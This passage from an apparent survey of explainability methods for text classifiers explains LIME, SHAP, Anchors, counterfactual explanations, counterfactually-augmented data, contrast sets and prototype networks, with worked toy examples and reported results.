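A word's true contribution is its coefficient times its value. LIME overstates this by about a third because, when it removes words, rescaling increases the values of those that remain, so each looks more influential than it is in the full text. The factor is roughly the same for every word, so the ranking stays the same. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the factor for a very wide bandwidth, but it also matched the program's output at the default setting.

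The bandwidth can change whether a word counts for or against a label. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, so the sign of a word's weight can depend on an arbitrary setting. Their detailed results cover only linear models and simple rules about which words are present. In a fine-tuned encoder, where a word's effect depends on its neighbours, a linear surrogate may fit badly even close to the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits, which can be estimated from the same altered copies used to fit it.

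### Different answers from the same text

Running LIME twice on the same text can produce two different explanations, because each run makes its own random deletions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", since copies far from the original text get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) objected that fitting the surrogate involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. When two words have nearly equal weights, a little noise can reverse their order, and if only one of them fits in the K-word explanation, it can determine which one the reader sees.

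More copies reduce the noise, but as in any random sample, halving the error takes about four times as many. This requires a lot of computation when every copy means a call to a large model. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights converge as the number of copies grows, but their bound is far too pessimistic to show how many are enough. For a text of 29 distinct words at the default bandwidth, it works out at more than 10^80 copies, even without its constant factors. In practice, 5,000 copies of such a text gave weights close to the predicted ones over 100 runs. Fixing the random seed makes the program repeat the same answer, but with the same sampling error. Adding copies doesn't help with choosing the bandwidth either, because it only makes the answer more precise for the bandwidth already chosen.

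### SHAP and the fair division of credit

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its winnings when some members had contributed more than others. His solution imagines the players joining the group one by one. Each player receives the amount by which the winnings rise when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. For a text, the words are the players and the classifier's output is the winnings. The Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is

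φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S of the other words, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present and |S| is their number. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Shapley values entered machine learning through work on tabular data. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) trace the idea to Lipovetsky and Conklin, who used Shapley values in 2001 to compare the attributes in a regression. They had to train a separate model for every subset of attributes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided this retraining by replacing the withheld attributes with values from the training data, and they sampled the subsets instead of trying them all. Kononenko had also co-invented the 2008 method that withheld one attribute at a time.

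Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), grew out of the observation that LIME and five other methods all produce a list of scores to be added up. They then asked which such list satisfies three requirements:

- **Local accuracy**: the scores, together with the output for an empty input, add up to the actual output.
- **Missingness**: a feature that is absent gets a score of zero.
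- **Consistency**: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or at least no less, whatever else is present, the feature's score does not fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy all three. It follows that LIME with its usual kernel must break local accuracy or consistency in some cases.

### Working through "not good"

Suppose a classifier scores an empty text 0, "not" −0.1, "good" +1.0 and "not good" −0.8. These scores are log-odds, which the logistic function turns into probabilities. The two words can be added to the empty text in only two orders.

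| Order | Change when "not" joins | Change when "good" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| "good" first | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.95** | **+0.15** |

The Shapley values for "not good" add up to −0.8, the score of the full text. Deleting one word at a time instead gives −1.8 for "not" and −0.7 for "good", which add up to −2.5.

"Good" changes sign because its effect depends on whether "not" is present. By itself it raises the score by 1.0, but after "not" it lowers the score by 0.7, since "not good" is a harsher judgement than "not" alone. Deletion measures only the effect after "not", while the Shapley value averages the two. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees +0.15 may well conclude that "good" made this text more positive. Removing it would in fact raise the score from −0.8 to −0.1.

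Lundberg and Lee asked people how they would divide the credit for a sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 for a patient with one symptom alone, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1, while deleting one symptom at a time gives −3 for each. The most common answer among 30 online workers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. These people knew the complete rule, so the experiment showed that Shapley values match a common sense of fairness but did not test whether they help anyone understand an unfamiliar model. None of the paper's experiments used text.

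### The cost of trying every subset

Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of words, which means more than a billion runs of the classifier for a text of 30 words. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to a sample of altered copies, as LIME does, but weights a copy that keeps k of the n words by

(n − 1) / [(number of ways to choose k words out of n) × k × (n − k)]

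With these weights, and with all subsets in the sample, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly. LIME gives a copy less weight the more words it has lost, whereas Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty, because these show the effect of a single word most clearly. In a nine-word text, a copy with one word left or one word missing gets 35 times the weight of a copy with four or five words left.

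The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one, so the linear model must match the classifier's output on both. For "not good", the scores a and b must therefore add up to −0.8. The other two copies have equal weights, so the method minimises (−0.1 − a)² + (1.0 − b)² under that condition. The solution is a = −0.95 and b = +0.15, as in the table. On longer texts the program can test only a sample of the subsets, so Kernel SHAP results also vary somewhat from run to run.

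### Anchors: words that are enough

A word score gives no hint of where else it applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, showed LIME explanations of two sentences from a neural sentiment classifier. In one of them "not" counted towards a positive label, and a reader who carried that lesson over to the other sentence would have been wrong. They proposed giving a rule instead. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier will almost always answer "positive". They called such a set of words an anchor, and defined it by two quantities:

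- **Precision** is the probability that an altered copy of the text keeps its label, provided that it still contains the anchor.
- **Coverage** is the probability that an altered copy contains the anchor at all.

Anchors looks for the set of words with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. It can only estimate precision by sampling, so it accepts a set when the samples give 95% confidence that the precision is high enough. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the idea, looked for the shortest set that was precise enough. Short sets usually have higher coverage, since a text is more likely to contain two given words than five.

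The search starts with no words and adds one at a time. At each stage it must find the most precise candidates with as few runs of the classifier as possible, which is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem. It repeatedly samples the candidate with the best average so far and its closest alternative, stopping when the first is ahead by a clear enough margin. It keeps the ten best sets at every stage so that one poor choice doesn't ruin the search. Explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Speed has remained a concern, and *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the same definitions but tries to save time by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

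The toy review shows how an anchor differs from an SEDC explanation. Suppose the program keeps or removes each word outside the anchor with equal probability. With no anchor, 75% of the copies stay negative. If "dull" is always kept, all of them do, because the score is −0.4 even when "brilliant" is present and "slow" is removed. The same is true if "slow" is always kept. Either word is therefore an anchor by itself, while an SEDC explanation must include both, because it is a set of words whose removal changes the label. The anchor is only reliable for texts like the sampled copies, though. "Brilliant, gripping and never dull" contains "dull" but scores +1.0, and the program would never have generated it because "gripping" does not occur in the original review.

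Anchors are least helpful when a prediction is close to the boundary between two labels, because almost any change can flip it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a census record that the model classified with a probability of 0.57. Its anchor had nine conditions and would apply to hardly anyone else. In their study, 26 students usually predicted a model's answers more accurately with anchors than with LIME, and always faster, but the tasks involved tables and questions about images, not text classification.

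Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, examined Anchors on text using a classifier that labels a review positive whenever it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor should contain both words, and it does when "very" occurs no more than four times. When "very" occurs five times, the anchor usually omits it. Anchors removes each occurrence separately with a probability of one half, so all five disappear in only 1 of 32 copies of the review, or about 3%. "Good" alone then has a precision of 97%, which passes the threshold of 95%. With four occurrences, its precision would be 94%. LIME avoids this problem because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

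For a linear classifier, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the best anchor consists of the words with the largest coefficients, adjusted for how rare each word is. The program's anchors matched this prediction well only when the classifier was uncertain. On Yelp reviews, the average overlap between the program's anchors and the predicted ones (the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.80 for reviews with a probability below 0.75, but 0.35 for all positive reviews. When the classifier is very confident, many different sets of words pass the threshold, and the program returns one of them more or less at random. The anchor is then one sufficient reason among many, and a second run may well produce a different one.

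### What stands in for a missing word

All three methods depend on the classifier's outputs for texts with missing words, but each defines "missing" differently. LIME deletes the words, which often leaves an encoder with only part of a sentence.

SHAP defines the output for a partial text more carefully: it should be the average over everything the missing words could have been, given the words that remain. After "the plot is", for example, the gap would mostly contain adjectives. Few programs can compute such an average, so Lundberg and Lee allow two shortcuts, treating the features as independent and replacing missing features with their average values. For a linear model with independent features, a word's score becomes its weight times the difference between its count in the text and its average count in the data. If "dull" occurs once in every tenth review, its score in the toy review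 is −1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = −1.35, not −1.5. "Gripping", which isn't in the review, gets 1.4 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.07 if one review in twenty contains it, because its absence slightly lowers the output. Two people can therefore run SHAP on the same classifier and the same review and get different scores if they choose different replacements for missing words.

As published, Anchors replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech, which keeps the sentences fairly natural. According to Lopardo and colleagues, however, the released program replaces them with the filler "UNK" by default. For a model that counts words, this is the same as deletion, provided that "UNK" was not in its training data. A model that reads whole sentences receives text unlike anything a person would write, so a precision of 97% may reflect its behavior on strings of fillers more than on reviews. The program can also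 use BERT to fill the gaps, and later variants such as LIME-LLM have a language model write the altered texts.

### Charts that some readers cannot read

In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) found that SHAP and LIME charts garbled the words of texts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which run from right to left. Both tools pass their labels to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Its older versions drew the letters in the wrong order and failed to join the letters of Arabic script, which change shape according to their position in a word. The scores themselves were unaffected.

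To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language, had a text-recognition program read them back, and divided the number of errors in each word by its length. A score near 0 means the program recovered the word, and a score near 1 means it recovered almost nothing. They tested the default labels and a common workaround, joining and reversing the letters before plotting, in both Matplotlib 3.10.8 and version 3.11.0, released in June 2026.

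| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The new version largely repairs the default labels. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mainly from the recognition program, which also makes errors on correctly drawn words in these languages. But the new version breaks the workaround, because Matplotlib now reverses letters that the programmer's code has already reversed. A chart that was readable before the update becomes unreadable, with no error message. The workaround never helped with Urdu, because fonts for Nastaliq, its usual style of writing, lack the ready-made joined letters that the workaround relies on.

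Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the labels correctly under both versions, although the charts still run from left to right. They did not test any of this on human readers, and text recognition may exaggerate the problem for Hebrew. Hebrew letters do not join, so they stay intact when a word is reversed. A patient reader can still decipher the word, but a program that compares it with the original counts most of the letters as wrong.

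## Counterfactual explanations for tables and images, and the first edited texts, 2017–2020

LIME, SHAP and Anchors mostly helped people who build or check classifiers. Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what would have to change for the bank to approve it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling them this. In their example, a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. They called this a counterfactual explanation, and the name is still used, although SEDC had produced similar explanations for documents since 2011.

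### The legal motive

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and many people expected it to create a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued that it contained no such binding right. The word "explanation" occurs only in Recital 71, which has no legal force. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues read as a general overview of the system, not the reasons for one decision. Companies also had reasons to resist a stronger duty, since it might expose trade secrets or help people game the system. Few applicants could make sense of a neural network's internals even if companies disclosed them.

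A counterfactual avoids most of these problems because it shows only how the output depends on facts about the applicant. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to provide one for every automated decision, whether or not the law required it, so that people could understand the decision, contest it, or change their circumstances and try again.

European law now gives people stronger rights to an explanation than it did in 2017. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an automated credit check, that the GDPR entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court suggested it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main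 elements of the decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which would include a text classifier that screens job applications but not a spam filter. The Act's general application date is 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, and Article 86 lies outside the sections that the 2026 amendments postponed. But those sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives their new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore seems to apply formally already, but people may not be able to rely on it before that date.

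### Changing the input instead of the weights

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input. For an input x and a desired output y′, they look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input. In practice, a program solves the problem for one value of λ, increases λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. This version needs gradients, so it requires more than black-box access.

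The choice of d decides which change counts as small. Wachter and colleagues recommended

d(x, x′) = the sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median in the data. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median, a raise of £15,000 counts as 1.5. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, also tends to leave most features untouched, which makes the explanation shorter.

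Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score (LSAT) and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. The search looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, it set race to meaningless values such as 0.9 and −0.3. They then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result, but one student now needed a grade average of 8.4, which was outside the normal range. Scaling each feature by its spread in the data kept the grade averages within that range. The MAD-weighted distance gave similar answers but left the grade averages unchanged. For example, one Black student would have received an average prediction if he or she had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the LSAT.

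This shows that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because the counterfactuals for white students changed only the LSAT score even though they came from the same network.

### Advice that people can follow

The closest counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. A tenant can't easily lower the rent, and nobody can become younger. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore generated several counterfactuals at once and rewarded them for differing from each other. Their program, DiCE, looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ that minimise

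average loss(f(cᵢ), y) + λ₁ × average dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The last term is the determinant of a matrix K whose entries are 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals at a distance D, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are at a distance of 1. Unlike the earlier squared term, the loss drops to zero once the output is safely past the threshold, so minimizing it does not push a narrow refusal to an overwhelming acceptance.

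On four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. Restarting the older search from random points produced more duplicates and failures as they asked for more suggestions. However, because DiCE's suggestions were more diverse, they were also further from the original input. A later paper, *DiCE-Extended* (2025), reports that models performed noticeably worse on DiCE's counterfactuals than on the original data, and suggests that some of the counterfactuals do not fit the decision boundaries of deep networks.

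A diverse set of counterfactuals could still include unrealistic advice. For a single 22-year-old woman in a service job, one route to a predicted income above $50,000 was to get a master's degree, marry, be 65 and be male. DiCE lets users set a permitted range for each feature or list the features that may change. The actionable-recourse tool, which *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) used for comparison, keeps immutable features fixed. Researchers use the term "actionability" for the requirement that a person be able to make the suggested changes. It matters much more to a loan applicant than to an engineer, who may learn more from the suggestion to be male because it exposes a possible bias.

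In this literature, a counterfactual is plausible if it looks like something that could occur in the data. (Elsewhere in explainable AI, plausibility refers to how convincing an explanation seems.) Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* that a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with two rooms but makes no sense. They also compare two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. The synthetic one was at a distance of 3.88 from the original but contained an unnatural spike, while the other, a real recording from the dataset, looked normal but was at a distance of 38.29.

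### Swapping parts of two photographs

A search for the closest counterfactual to an image usually finds one that looks the same as the original, because tiny changes to many pixels can alter a network's label. Researchers had studied such adversarial examples for years. Wachter and colleagues observed that these are counterfactuals "by a different name", and warned that a counterfactual input must be close to the original and also come from a possible world.

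Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoided invented pixels by borrowing from a second photograph. Suppose a network labels a bird a crested auklet and someone asks why it isn't a red-faced cormorant. The program takes a photograph that the network labels as a cormorant and does the following:

1. Run both photographs through the first part of the network, which turns each into a grid of cells, with a list of numbers for each cell.
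2. Replace one cell of the auklet's grid with one cell of the cormorant's, and let the rest of the network compute the new probability of "cormorant". Do this for every pair of cells.
3. Keep the swap that raises the probability most, and repeat with the remaining cells until the label changes.

For these two birds, the program picked out the beaks. A heatmap of important regions might also have marked the crown and the slender neck, but both species share many such features. The exhaustive search is slow, since a grid of 16 by 16 cells allows 65,536 swaps per round. A faster gradient-based version found the same solution in about 80% of cases on a collection of bird photographs. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these explanations along with the training photographs.

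The method swaps numbers inside the network, so it doesn't produce a picture of an auklet with a cormorant's beak. It also doesn't ensure that a beak replaces a beak. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) added that condition in *Making Heads or Tails* and reported explanations that were 27% more consistent in this respect. More recent methods generate new image content instead. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) allow changes only inside a region chosen in advance, so that the reader knows where to look.

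### Why this and not that

The auklet question has a form that psychologists and philosophers had long studied. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed their work and concluded that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened instead of something else they had expected. Such contrastive questions are easier to answer, because one needs to know only how the two cases differ, not every cause of what happened. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of a bird that someone might have taken for a magpie. It helps to explain that a magpie has white coloring and a larger wingspan, but not to list the bird's beak, feathers, wings and feet, because magpies have those too.

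The philosophical case is less settled. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for it even if it were. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations also differ slightly. A contrastive explanation describes the difference between two outcomes, while a counterfactual one gives a small change to the input that would produce another outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when there are only two labels. Asking why a review is negative and not positive is close to asking what would make it positive.

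Miller's review gave researchers a reason to expect that people would find counterfactuals helpful, but few of them tested this. Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that only 21% or 25% had been tested on users (their paper gives both figures). Only seven had been compared with another method in a user study. Most of the studies found that counterfactuals helped, but often they compared them with giving no explanation. Instead of testing their methods on users, researchers reported distances and counts of changed features, without evidence that these measures tracked what people find useful. The little evidence available counted against simply minimising the number of changes. In experiments at the University of Ulm, people rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much higher than those with one.

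### No small step between two words

The optimisation that works for incomes fails on text. The toy review "brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow" has a score of −1.6. Suppose the program adjusts its word counts as if they were incomes, treating a change of one in any count as equally large. The smallest change that brings the score up to zero lowers the count of "dull" from 1 to −0.07, which is as meaningless as a race of −0.3. If the program forbids negative counts, it removes "dull" and adds 0.07 of the word "gripping". Rounding to whole words takes "gripping" out again and leaves the score negative, at −0.1. The MAD-weighted distance fails too. A word that occurs in fewer than half of the reviews has a median count of zero and a MAD of zero, so the formula divides by zero for nearly the whole vocabulary.

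A network that uses embeddings has a similar problem, since a small step along the gradient produces a vector that matches no word. If the program then picks the nearest word, it will probably get "dull" back. A larger step may reach a word that doesn't fit the sentence. Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of how much an edit changes the meaning, because opposites such as "dull" and "gripping" occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings.

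DiCE handles categories, such as a person's type of employment, by giving each option a value between 0 and 1 during the search and choosing the option with the largest value at the end. This is manageable with a few options per feature. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 5 × 10^38 ways to fill the nine positions of the toy review, and almost all of them are gibberish.

Still, replacing words can do more than deleting them. Swapping "dull" for "gripping" flips the toy review's label with one edit (score +1.3), while deletion needs two. No deletion can make "brilliant acting" negative, but replacing "brilliant" with "dull" lowers the score to −1.4. Wachter and colleagues had noted that SEDC's search could not easily be extended to adding words. A program that adds words needs a way to choose ones that make sense in context, and in 2019 the simplest solution was to ask people.

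### Reviews rewritten by hand

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers wanted better training data, not explanations of a particular classifier, and the editing involved no classifier. The edits therefore changed the correct label, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the label that a model gives. When an edit changes one of these labels but not the other, the model has misclassified at least one of the two versions of the text.

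The researchers sampled 2,500 reviews from IMDb, a film website, and asked two workers to revise each review. The revised version had to fit the opposite label, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. After checking the results by hand, the researchers kept one revision for each of 2,440 reviews and split these into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

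Workers made many edits that no deletion method could find. They changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes", raised a rating from 3 to 8 stars, turned praise into sarcasm with quotation marks, and wrote that a fantastic world was "supposed to be" fantastic. They also disagreed about where to edit, so there is evidently no single minimal edit for a program to find. The positions that two workers changed in the same review overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews.

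The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers on original and revised test reviews: a support vector machine (SVM) that uses word counts, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM: original / revised | LSTM: original / revised | BERT: original / revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
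| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and their revisions | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones. One reason was its reliance on words such as "horror" and "romantic", which indicate the genre rather than the writer's opinion. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so "horror" occurs about equally often under both labels in the combined data, and an SVM trained on that data gives it little weight. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because it was pretrained on a large amount of other text.

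Kaushik and colleagues did the same for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and found larger drops. BERT, fine-tuned on 500,000 original pairs, was 90.4% accurate on the original test pairs but 54.3% accurate on pairs whose first sentence workers had rewritten. An LSTM that saw only the second sentence classified 69% of the original pairs correctly, even though the label is supposed to depend on both sentences.

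### Whether training on the edits helps

Models trained on the combined reviews also did better on text from other sources. Training BERT on originals and revisions instead of 3,400 originals raised its score from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. But the edits also left detectable patterns, and BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy.

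Later results were mixed. Huang, Liu and Bowman reported in 2020 that models trained on the revised inference data generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust. Joshi and He suggested in 2022 that this happens because editors change only some of the words that matter, and a model can learn to ignore the rest. If every editor of the toy review replaces "dull" but leaves "slow", then "slow" occurs under both labels, just like "horror", and loses its weight although it was a real criticism. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, blamed the insistence on minimal edits. They had a language model make larger, more varied changes, and the resulting training data worked better than the hand-edited reviews in some settings. Explanations and training examples may therefore need edits of different sizes.

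### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used hand-edited texts only for testing. A contrast set is a small group of inputs close to one test example, usually with a different correct label. Formally, it is a sample of the points x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, where d is a distance, together with their correct labels. Gardner and colleagues had experts judge this distance because they found that more useful than the formal measures available for text. For example, changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim "should uniforms be worn at school" turns an argument against the claim into one for it.

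Language researchers, usually the people who had built the original dataset, made contrast sets for ten datasets. They edited without seeing a model's output, so that the edits would not merely target one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model got every example right, including the original. The table shows three of the text classification datasets.

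| Dataset | Edited examples | Original accuracy | Accuracy on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment) | 488 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 217 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 339 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. Outside classification, some models did far worse, and consistency fell to 17.3% on a test of grammatical analysis. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a few edits can show that a decision boundary is wrong but not that it is right everywhere near the example.

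Gardner and colleagues advised against automating this work. They argued that a program usually needs a model that can already do the task to move a text across the boundary between two labels. This is a serious obstacle to building a test, where the new label must be correct. It matters less for explaining a classifier, because the program only has to change the label the classifier assigns, and it can check that by running the classifier.

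## Prototype methods from images to text, 2018–2025

When a set of deleted words made no sense to a reader, Martens and Provost showed the most similar training page instead. Prototype models make such comparisons part of the classification, computing a text's label from its distances to a limited number of stored examples.

### Choosing representative examples

Before prototype methods used neural networks, the problem was choosing which examples to store. Bien and Tibshirani (2011) treated this as a covering problem in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*. Their method draws a ball of fixed radius around every training example, then chooses for each class a small set of examples whose balls contain as many members of that class and as few members of other classes as possible. A new case gets the label of the nearest chosen example. The method needs many prototypes if the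 radius is small, but as the radius grows, the balls start to include examples from other classes.

Kim, Rudin and Shah's Bayesian Case Model (2014) sorts the data into clusters and describes each by one real example and the features that matter for that cluster. For a cluster of bad reviews, this might be one review with the words "plot" and "tedious" marked. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's MMD-critic (2016) also shows atypical examples, because a reader who sees only typical ones can conclude that all the data look like them. It picks prototypes whose distribution matches that of the whole dataset as closely as possible, then adds "criticisms", which are examples from the regions that the prototypes represent worst.

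Bien and Tibshirani's method and MMD-critic both need a similarity measure chosen in advance, and the obvious one for text, comparing word counts, works badly. The toy review "brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow" and the past review "good cast, tedious story" mean nearly the same thing, but they share no words, so comparing their word counts shows no similarity. A neural network can learn a space in which such texts lie close together, but nobody can check the distances in that space by hand.

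Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the Bayesian Case Model and the first two prototype networks described below, is the best-known advocate of models that are interpretable by design. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, she argued that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the model on every input, it would be the same as the model, and people could use it instead. Because it doesn't, it is wrong for some inputs, and a user can't tell which. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her evidence was strongest for tables whose columns mean something to people. Prototype networks were an attempt to extend her argument to data without such columns, such as pixels and embeddings.

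### Handwritten digits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built one of the first such networks. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who erased words from film reviews.) They objected that one can easily produce several convincing post hoc explanations of the same prediction that conflict with each other, none of them the real reason. Their own network classifies images of handwritten digits as follows:

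1. An encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into a vector of 40 numbers.
2. A prototype layer stores 15 vectors of the same length and computes the squared distance from the image's vector to each.
3. A linear layer gives each digit a score, which is a weighted sum of the 15 distances, and the network converts the scores into probabilities.

A fourth part, the decoder, turns a vector back into an image so that a person can look at the prototypes. The network learns the weight of each prototype's distance in each digit's score, so every prototype can influence every digit. If there were instead one prototype per digit, and each digit's score were minus the distance to its prototype, the network would choose the digit with the nearest prototype.

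Training minimizes the sum of four terms:

classification loss + λ × reconstruction error + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

The reconstruction error measures how much the decoder's output differs from the original images. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image. It keeps the prototypes close to real digits, because a vector far from all of them might decode into a meaningless blur. R₂ is the average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype, and it keeps a prototype near every training image.

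The network classified 99.22% of 10,000 test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size, a difference of one digit. This result is encouraging, but digits are an easy test. The weak point was the decoder, which failed to produce realistic prototypes when researchers trained the network on natural images.

### Parts of a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, removed the decoder and compared parts of images instead of whole images. Their network, ProtoPNet, became the template for nearly all later work. One of its tasks was to distinguish 200 bird species, using ten prototypes for each.

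An encoder turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector of a few hundred numbers. Every prototype is a vector of the same length. The prototype layer compares it with all 49 cells and keeps only the highest similarity, so a prototype of a head can match a head anywhere in the photograph. For a squared distance d² between a cell and a prototype, the similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

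The constant ε prevents the similarity from becoming infinite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 1.61 for a squared distance of 0.25 and 0.22 for a squared distance of 4. The highest possible value is 9.21.

A linear layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the similarities. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose there are only two species with one prototype each, and the best matches in a photograph have the two distances above, which give similarities of 1.61 and 0.22. The first species scores 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 1.50 and the second 0.22 − 0.5 × 1.61 = −0.58, so the first has a probability of 0.89. The explanation consists of these numbers, the matching part of the photograph and the picture of the prototype. In Chen and colleagues' example, the head of a clay-colored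 sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to one of Brewer's sparrow.

Training has three stages, which can be repeated:

1. Adjust the encoder and the prototypes while the weights of the linear layer stay fixed.
2. Replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of its own class.
3. Adjust the weights of the linear layer and leave everything else alone.

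The first stage minimizes

classification loss + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

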